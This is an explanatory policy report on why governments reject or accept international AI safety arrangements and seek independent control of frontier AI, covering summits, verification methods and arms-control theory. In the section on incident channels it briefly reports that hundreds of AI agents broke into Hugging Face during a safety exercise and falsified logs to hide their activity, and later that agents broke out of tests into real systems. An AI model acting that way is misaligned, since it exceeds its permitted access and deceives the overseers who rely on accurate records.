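# Why some states refuse cooperative AI safety arrangements and seek independent control of frontier AI

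## What AI safety arrangements ask of states, and what independent control means

A government that wants the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and fears its dangers has two decisions to make. The first is whether to join international arrangements that let other states learn something about the AI systems built on its territory, and perhaps gain a say over them. The second is whether to rely on systems that foreign companies build and run or pay to develop the capability at home. These decisions are separate, so a government can join or refuse such arrangements whether it buys AI from abroad or builds its own.

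Most governments decide from a weak position because two countries host most of the leading developers. The United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15 per cent, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The main American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the main Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. The United States is ahead in late 2026, but Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

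### The technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No natural line separates these models from the rest, so lawmakers use a measurable proxy, the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the European Union's AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk". Any such threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation.

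Training produces a model's weights, the numbers it has learned. They form a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Compute means computing power, which comes from the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models.

Outsiders can use a model in one of two ways. With provider access, the model stays on the company's systems, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The company sets the terms, can change them, and can close an account in minutes. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and others run them on their own machines. Nobody can recall the copies that have been downloaded, although the developer can withhold its next model.

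### What a government hands over

A safety arrangement is any declaration, communication channel, agreement or treaty by which states commit to reducing risks from AI. These range from a summit statement to inspections of data centres by foreign inspectors, so the meaning of a refusal to cooperate depends on what the government would have had to give up.

A political declaration requires the least of states. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Each government makes a public promise, but the pledge as reported does not let either side inspect the other's command centres, and a breach might never be discovered.

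An incident channel requires states to share information, some of it embarrassing. The United States and China agreed to create one in September 2026, alongside a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. In a recent incident of this kind, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried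 to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the agents had reached Chinese networks, a useful warning from Washington would have included which systems they had entered and whether anyone had stopped them.

Triolo also points out that before either government can notify the other, it needs a domestic rule requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold and some technical staff. Even this modest arrangement therefore requires states to regulate their own companies.

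Disclosure is broader because it covers routine practice as well as accidents. Under a transparency commitment, one government would owe another a document describing, for example, the tests a developer runs before release and the results that would make it hold a model back. Companies already publish similar information. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 with frontier safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions that developers intend to apply as their models improve. Washington and Beijing have moved slightly towards this kind of exchange. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). However, such documents are weak evidence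 of conduct, because the discloser writes them and they describe what developers intend to do.

In an outside evaluation, the government, or a developer under its authority, lets a foreign or international team choose the questions and test the model directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to do this with limited exposure. The developer loads the weights into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and the evaluators run their tests there without either side seeing the other's sensitive data. The evaluators need proof that these weights are the ones in actual use, since otherwise a developer could submit a harmless model and deploy another. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state trying to break the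 seal. The tests are also immature, so a state might take the risk of opening its model and still not satisfy anyone. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

The heaviest demand is a limit on development that others can verify without relying on the state's word. In most proposals the limit is a ceiling on training compute, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Under their own proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit development above a threshold and could pause it. A government that signed would hand over an inventory of its AI chips and their locations, admit inspectors to count them, and accept cameras to check that none were removed. It would also keep a register of what the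 chips were used for. Inspectors could check the register by re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

That register must be nearly complete. A site with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs 10¹⁹ operations per second in total and reaches 10²⁵ in a million seconds, or under twelve days. To show that it had not crossed a 10²⁵ ceiling during a year, the operator would have to account for about 97 per cent of the site's working time. Splitting a forbidden training run among many sites makes verification harder still, which is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

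*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that a state can use unilaterally, without the other state's consent ("national technical means"), from those that need access for inspectors or special hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes on-site inspection with staff interviews as the gold standard in arms control, and warns that data centre inspections would need careful design to protect trade secrets. Better hardware could make verification less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they survey need years of research before they can be used, so inspectors will need physical access until then.

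The five levels are only roughly ordered. Counting chips reveals how much compute a state has and where it is, but may reveal nothing about how the state's models work. An evaluation could put the model weights at risk. A government that cares more about protecting its designs than hiding its capacity might well prefer chip inspections to evaluations.

### Degrees of independent control

The other decision concerns supply, for which governments and companies use a looser term, "AI sovereignty". Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They propose scoring it from 0 to 1, with one fraction for the domestic share of a country's compute and another for the domestic share of its frontier models. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, instead emphasize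 choice. They consider a state sovereign insofar as it can make deliberate, independent decisions about AI, even with foreign suppliers.

Independent control is easier to test for if it is defined more narrowly, as the ability to run, change and keep using an AI system without another state's permission. It comes in degrees, because different people may hold different parts of a system. CSET speaks of "partial sovereignty" for this reason, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. The parts that matter most are chips, data centres, weights, staff and terms of use.

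A single score for a state's control over AI can mislead, because foreign companies may operate the data centres on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, with data to the third quarter of 2024, and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. This estimate is rough, since the study could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects. International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies wherever they work, so a data centre with an American operator may be subject to the authority of both the United States and the host country. A study by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, listed in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权*, adds the chip vendor's nationality as a separate level of sovereignty, after territory and ownership.

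Terms of use are just as easy to misread. Microsoft sells governments a cloud service in which the customer keeps the encryption keys, so Microsoft cannot read the customer's data. But holding the keys would not keep the service running if the US government ordered Microsoft to suspend it. Microsoft has promised to fight such orders in court, at least in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues take that promise as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies.

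The table applies the definition to three arrangements that governments might all describe as having "our own AI".

| | Foreign model through provider access | Open weights on imported chips | Own model on domestic chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The provider's | The state's, but new ones may need a foreign licence | Domestic design and supply |
| Data centres | The provider's choice | At home; control depends on the operator | At home, under a domestic operator |
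| Weights | Never leave the provider | A permanent copy; the next version is up to the publisher | The state's or its companies' |
| Staff | Users | Enough to host and adapt a model | Enough to train one from scratch |
| Terms of use | The provider's, open to change | The licence on the published weights | Domestic law |

A state that can only access a model through a provider cannot do any of these three things independently, even if it has good local engineers. It can run the model only while the provider and the provider's government allow it, and it can change only what the provider lets it change.

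Whether open weights on imported chips give a state independent control depends on the time horizon. Today the state can run and adapt the model, and no foreign government can switch it off remotely, provided that a domestic operator runs the machines and the chips have no remote controls. In five years the chips will be old and the state will need new ones. Singapore is close to this position. CSET reports that it has created open-source language models for Southeast Asia but makes no cutting-edge AI chips of its own. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, exempting companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule targeted Chinese firms renting American chips through third countries, but it also affects Singapore's own operators,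 who can use their existing chips without permission but may not be able to replace them.

China comes nearest to the last column, with domestic developers and Huawei's Ascend chips. But Chinese companies probably still had a use for American chips, since the November rule would otherwise have had little purpose. The United States does not fit the column perfectly either. *Sovereign AI* (2025) observes that American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. No state has complete independent control by this definition, so it is more useful to compare the permissions each one still needs.

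The definition also includes *ability*, which money alone does not supply. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, finds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. A ministry that has many chips but nobody who can keep a model running on them lacks independent control, even though it needs no one's permission.

### Refusing to be inspected and refusing to depend

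A government's motives for building its own AI can be quite separate from motives for rejecting safety rules, though people often conflate the two. Stanford FSI reports that in many middle powers and emerging economies, the debate about sovereignty centers on dependence, market concentration and political subordination, and that shared catastrophic risks have not been central to it. A government with these concerns may have no objection to safety inspectors.

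France shows that a state can refuse to depend on non-European AI suppliers and still accept scrutiny. It backs domestic developers such as Mistral AI and wants public procurement to favour European suppliers, but its developers are subject to the EU's AI Act, like any others that sell in Europe. France helps write those rules, however, so accepting them is easier than admitting American or Chinese inspectors to a French data centre would be.

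The opposite combination is to refuse inspection but accept dependence. A defence ministry would fit this description if it rented a foreign model for its analysts, was content to keep renting, and would not let any international body examine what it did with the model or what else ran in its data centres. The United States comes near this combination, though from a position of strength. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported, and American developers rely on chips from Asian factories. The fit is loose because reluctance about guardrails is broader than a refusal of inspectors.

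A state can decide separately whether to join safety arrangements and whether to seek independent control, but each choice affects the other. The Stanford memo suggests that Washington could offer foreign users assured access, a promise not to cut them off, in exchange for safety and security commitments. Under such a bargain, a government that refused the commitments could also lose access. Independence also makes inspection harder. Scher and Thiergart note that compute is easier to monitor when few governments hold much of it, and each state that builds a large capability of its own is another government whose consent inspectors need.

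## Which states have refused since 2025, and the reasons they gave

The international AI texts that the United States, China and Britain declined in 2025 and 2026 were all political declarations. None would have legally bound a signatory or let foreign officials into a data centre, so the refusals are hard to use as evidence for a theory about inspection. But the governments sometimes gave reasons, and all three accepted other arrangements in the same period, which helps show what they objected to.

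### Paris, February 2025

Britain began a series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 to build agreement on the dangers of frontier models. France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025 and shifted the emphasis to innovation and investment. eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration* reports that the closing statement contained a non-binding pledge to make AI sustainable and keep it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The statement's priorities also included "promoting the coordination of international governance", according to Katz's *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (2025). Sixty countries and organisations signed, including China, India, Japan, Canada and Australia. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries, which is consistent if the sixty include the European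 Union and the African Union Commission, which also signed.

The British government said it stayed out because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Taken at face value, this is a complaint that the text was too weak. A spokesperson also said that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest, but this reason is too general to show what Britain objected to. Britain signed a cybersecurity agreement at the same summit and joined the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI, according to eWeek, so it was not boycotting the event or objecting to sustainability.

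The American reason is less clear. *The Times* of London reported during the summit that the United States had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. RUSI's commentary repeats this and adds that many people at the time attributed the refusal partly to language about diversity and inclusion. The final text still called for "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" (DW, 2025), so American negotiators probably did not get everything they wanted. Mentioning the subjects they reportedly objected to would not have revealed anything about an American model.

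Vice President JD Vance said in his speech to delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and he criticised European rules that already applied to American companies. But eWeek also quotes him asking for "international regulatory regimes that foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it".

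### The United Nations and A Coruña

The American position had become more general by September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The American argument no longer included the regimes that Vance had been willing to consider in February. That same week, an open letter from scientists and former politicians asked governments for "clear and verifiable red lines". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* judged it unlikely that either the United States or China would slow down to enact them.

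In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles. The signatories included South Korea, Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Ukraine, but the United States and China did not sign, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Signatories also agreed to share information about their national oversight arrangements, but only "where consistent with national security", so a government could sign and still disclose nothing.

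Reuters reported no explanation from Washington or Beijing, but others at the summit offered some. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each player does better without restraint whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to none. The comparison suits a binding limit better than these principles, which left every signatory free to build the same weapons as before. The comparison is more plausible if American officials expected their own lawyers and commanders to take the principles seriously while a rival ignored them.

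Several delegates instead said that poor relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a more modest "blueprint for action" at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. By the next summit, the text had become more specific and the American president had changed, so the American reversal alone cannot show which of these mattered.

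### The call of September 2026 and the Paris Call

The most demanding of these texts is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it on 21 September 2026, during the UN's high-level week, after incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real systems. Its 22 signatories are the European Commission's president and leaders or ministers from 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stubb's office gives the same total in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Some press reports say 21 countries, probably because both Finland's president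 and its prime minister signed.

The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding. Governments would still have to negotiate any agency, testing regime or thresholds.

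The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Dutch government's call for control of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The published text doesn't explain why, so their reasons have to be inferred from what each government said or did around that time.

Two days before the launch, US President Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement of his own during his country's coming G20 presidency, so his absence is poor evidence that he opposes oversight.

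France's absence from the September call is even less informative, because France produced its own text seven weeks later. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants, many by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers approvingly to the September call. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office, names six states whose leaders signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of Britain and Japan and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part in the meeting, but their countries are not among the six.

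Ten companies also signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. Developers who sign agree to publish the known risks and limits of their systems, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The evaluations are to focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. Signatories would put all but the sensitive results in a public repository. The Élysée's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same article reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That sounds like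 a reservation about common rules, but the summary is second-hand, and she may not have meant it as a reason for not signing.

### What Washington and Beijing accepted

The White House announced the incident channel and the dialogue with China four days after the September call. In its fact sheet, it scheduled the next round of talks for no later than November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

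Bessent said that under the Shenzhen understanding of 19 November, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that competition between the two countries would not affect this, according to AsiaOne. VOA found that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. No text therefore specifies which military actions count as major, or whether a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds counts as human involvement. The public account of the agreement also comes from the American side. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called at the talks for AI to remain under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's version but much less specific.

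At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". His opposition to regulation and his call to watch AI, both reported by VOA, are consistent if he meant that only the American government should do the watching. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

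The United States had also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains on 15 November, four days before Shenzhen, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The signatories promised to work together to protect sensitive technologies, defined as those that "hostile actors" could use to gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. They plan working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The United States is evidently willing to sign AI declarations with groups of states when the purpose is to keep technology away from rivals.

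### China, Russia and India

China presents itself as a supporter of international AI governance. In Paris in 2025, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said China was willing to work with others to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI, according to eWeek. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings". Tseng reports this for The Epoch Times, an outlet hostile to the Chinese government, but the wording is similar to that of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups, and it supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

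This makes China's absence in September 2026 harder to explain than America's. The leaders who signed the call asked UN members to explore almost exactly this kind of institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observes that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown in AI, so opposition to one would not explain China's absence. Beijing may have objected to verification and to independent evaluators with real access to models, two parts of the call that had no obvious counterpart in China's general support for UN governance. It may equally have disliked signing a text that two European leaders had drafted, or preferred to deal with Washington directly four days later. Without a Chinese statement on the call, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

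India's attitude to oversight looks inconsistent if judged by what it has signed. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*, and India signed the statement. It did not sign the September call. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" through diversified and trusted supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Signing the declaration suggests that India is worried about whom it depends on and is prepared to manage the problem with partners, but gives very little indication of whether it would let outsiders test an Indian model.

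Russia's public argument has also been about dependence. Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow in November 2025 that Russia could not allow critical dependence on foreign systems, which he treated as a matter of sovereignty. Russia was also missing from the September call, which this argument does not explain.

### What signing would have cost

Signing the Paris statement would have required the United States to give up almost no secrecy or capability, but it would have been politically awkward. Trump's administration would have endorsed language on sustainability and inclusion that it was fighting at home, and a call for coordinated governance that Europeans could have quoted in later disputes over their rules for American companies. The A Coruña principles would have been a little more demanding, since commanders and arms buyers might have had to explain departures from them, but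 the national security exception allowed either power to withhold anything it wanted to hide.

The September call is different because only a government can make a test mandatory. An American president who signed it would have endorsed a legal duty on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, two days after promising to protect the industry. Iceland's prime minister could endorse the same duty without imposing it on any leading domestic developer. On CSET's figures, the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the 20 signatory states share the remaining tenth with Britain, France, Japan, India and every other country. Eight of the 20 are EU members, whose developers are already subject to the AI Act.

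So most signatories were asking for restraint from companies in other countries. They could still be sincere, because a state with no frontier developer is exposed to accidents at foreign ones but has no authority over them, and an international body is one of the few ways it could get a say. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued similarly that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. The signatories also insisted that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries' access to AI's benefits, which is what a buyer of the technology would want.

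Finland, like France, supports oversight and is wary of depending on foreign suppliers. Its foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, argues that a state should know who controls the computing power it needs and what happens if it loses access. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, she adds that this "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI". International oversight would require little of Finland, because it is not trying to build the kind of model that overseers would examine.

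Hosting a leading developer only partly explains who stayed out. France, Japan and India are well behind the two leading powers in frontier AI and also did not sign, and Britain's most important developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Only two states are clearly at the frontier, and no reasons are on record for several of the others, so the September list cannot show how strongly owning the technology affects a government's willingness to sign.

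### Telling a security objection from a quarrel or indifference

If a government's security objection is genuine, it should object to the same exposure whoever proposes it. If it objects to the host or the forum instead, it should be willing to accept terms from one partner that it refuses from another. An indifferent government should not negotiate. The table lists what the United States, China and Britain did, for comparison with these expectations.

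| Date | Text or understanding | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declined | Signed | Declined |
| February 2026 | A Coruña principles on military AI | Declined | Declined | Signed |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for control of frontier models | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| 25 September 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party |
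| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Took part, not listed as signing | Not listed as signing | Took part, not listed as signing |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Not a party | Signed |
| 19 November 2026 | Oral understanding on military decisions | Agreed | Agreed, by Bessent's account | Not a party |

US negotiators reportedly fought over the wording in Paris in 2025, and the United States sent its treasury secretary to Macron's meeting in November 2026, so indifference is the easiest explanation to rule out for its refusal.

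Security concerns alone do not explain the American record well either. In February 2026 the United States would not join 35 countries in affirming human responsibility for AI weapons, but in November it made a substantively similar commitment with China, its main rival, agreeing that humans must take part in major military decisions. The incident channel may even require more disclosure than the declarations did, since to give a useful warning Washington would have to tell Beijing that an American system had failed, and roughly how. If a government were mainly concerned with hiding its weaknesses, we would expect it to make such commitments with its allies first.

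However, under the incident channel, each government decides what to tell the other and when, and an oral understanding leaves even more discretion. Independent evaluation and verification would take some of that discretion away. Both powers have accepted arrangements in which they control disclosure, but neither has endorsed the September text, which pointed towards a system in which they would not. This pattern is equally compatible with a security concern and with a dislike of letting other countries influence American regulation, which is the objection that Vance, Kratsios and Trump actually voiced.

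OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the ten signatories of the Paris Call, although they would be among the first to lose if independent evaluation threatened the secrets of American models. Google and Meta did not sign. Companies do not carry a state's military risks, and a voluntary promise lets them choose their evaluators and withhold sensitive results. Even so, the signatures make it harder to argue that this degree of openness was too dangerous for the US government to endorse.

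China has a stronger case for a security objection in military matters. It signed the general statement in Paris but did not join the military blueprint in Seoul or the military principles in A Coruña, so its refusals correspond more closely to the subject than to the host or the year. However, two military summits are a small sample, and China's acceptance of the Shenzhen understanding shows that it can accept at least one unwritten military commitment with the United States.

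The evidence suggests that Britain did not refuse out of fear of exposure. It said that the Paris statement did too little on security, and a year later it signed the more specific principles in A Coruña. Signing them also suggests that Britain does not simply follow Washington. It seems more likely that Britain stayed out of the September and November texts to save its effort for its own G20 initiative, although Burnham has not given that as his reason.

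The best remaining argument that Washington had a security motive is that signing a first declaration might eventually lead to inspections. Støre wants an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a government that expects to turn away such an agency's inspectors has a reason to refuse even a declaration that only proposes to explore creating one. Trump's September remark about guardrails and American leadership comes closest to this argument, but he would have said the same thing if he feared that rules would slow American companies down.

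## Why a state may refuse to be inspected

The security argument for refusing inspection comes from arms control. An agreement to restrain AI is worth signing only if outsiders can detect cheating, and they can do that only if the inspected state discloses something about what it is doing. A rival can use what it learns, and the harm to the inspected state may outweigh the benefit of the agreement. A state that expects this should refuse inspection even if it likes the proposed limits and intends to keep them.

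A state may refuse inspection because an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating could also reveal enough to harm it. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. For AI, the most doubtful part of this argument is that detecting cheating requires harmful disclosure, because researchers have proposed ways to check compliance with a rule while revealing little else.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

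Rivals in an arms race spend heavily to reach a balance they could have negotiated without the expense. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so rarely let their rivals inspect them. They consider the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can allow inspections.

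The model has two states, one that may arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state either offers a way to divide whatever the two dispute or takes a costly action, such as an attack or a build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest secretly in new weapons, at a cost of k and with probability λ of success. If the investment has not succeeded by the end of the round, the watching state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when monitors are present.

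A deal deters secret arming when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides a conflict or an arms race. The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose. It loses the surplus if its attempt to build weapons succeeds, because the weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and the monitors notice it. The right side is what the state expects to gain. W is the value of a conflict to the newly armed state, V is what it gets after the other side catches and punishes it, and δ discounts payoffs that arrive a round later. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the expected loss from cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring had no side effects, some level short of perfect detection would support a deal however great the temptation to cheat.

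Monitoring can also improve the watching state's prospects in a war, because inspectors may find a base's weak points or recruit informants there. If those prospects improve enough, the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the bargain, and it cannot make a believable promise not to. The arming state avoids this commitment problem by refusing inspections. A deal therefore needs monitoring that is thorough enough to deter cheating but not so thorough that the watching state would exploit it, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

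The trade-off disappears when a state can watch its rival well enough from outside, with satellites or spies. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement monitored this way a closed deal, and they call one that needs the inspected state's cooperation an open deal. In their basic model only one side can arm, but they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can, as the United States and China can.

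### A worked example

A simpler calculation than Coe and Vaynman's model shows how quickly the room for a deal can disappear. The calculation is original to this report, uses invented numbers, and counts the harm from inspection as a direct loss to the inspected state.

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth B to a state and undetected cheating is worth a larger amount, G. Inspection detects cheating with probability t. The state also loses secrets worth ct to it, whether or not it cheats, so more thorough inspection does more harm. If inspectors detect cheating, both sides return to a race worth 0.

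A state that complies gets B − ct, and a state that cheats can expect (1 − t)G − ct. Complying is at least as good as cheating if B ≥ (1 − t)G, so t must be at least 1 − B/G. But the state will sign only if complying is also at least as good as the race, which requires B − ct ≥ 0, so t can be at most B/c.

| B | G | c | Lowest t that deters cheating | Highest t the state accepts | Is a deal possible? |
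|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes, from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Only at exactly 0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |

In the second row, the only change is that inspection does more harm, and no level of inspection now satisfies both conditions. Satellites could make the deal possible again. If they detected cheating with probability 0.2 without harming the inspected state, inspectors would have to supply only the rest. The harm to the state would then be 8(t − 0.2), and it would accept a t of up to 0.7, so any t from 0.6 to 0.7 would satisfy both conditions.

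In the last row, inspection is no more harmful than in the first, but the state values restraint half as much, so the deal fails. A government that shares Trump's view of AI as almost entirely good sees little to gain from restraint and would turn down even fairly harmless inspections. Observers can therefore infer little from its refusal about how much it fears exposure.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

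After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed the most intrusive visits. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own survival. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA was helping his domestic opponents and had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Refusing inspection is therefore poor evidence that a state is breaking the rule being checked.

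Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it in time. The same governments could not agree to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain resisted inspection, partly because it was weaker than it looked. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might learn that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

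The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and Open Skies. Most later Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside the other's territory. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellite surveillance had improved.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because mobile launchers could be hidden from satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have exposed stealth technology and radar. In the second round, they asked for access to a single production site. They also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing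 the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals objected to inspection mostly to hide incompetence.

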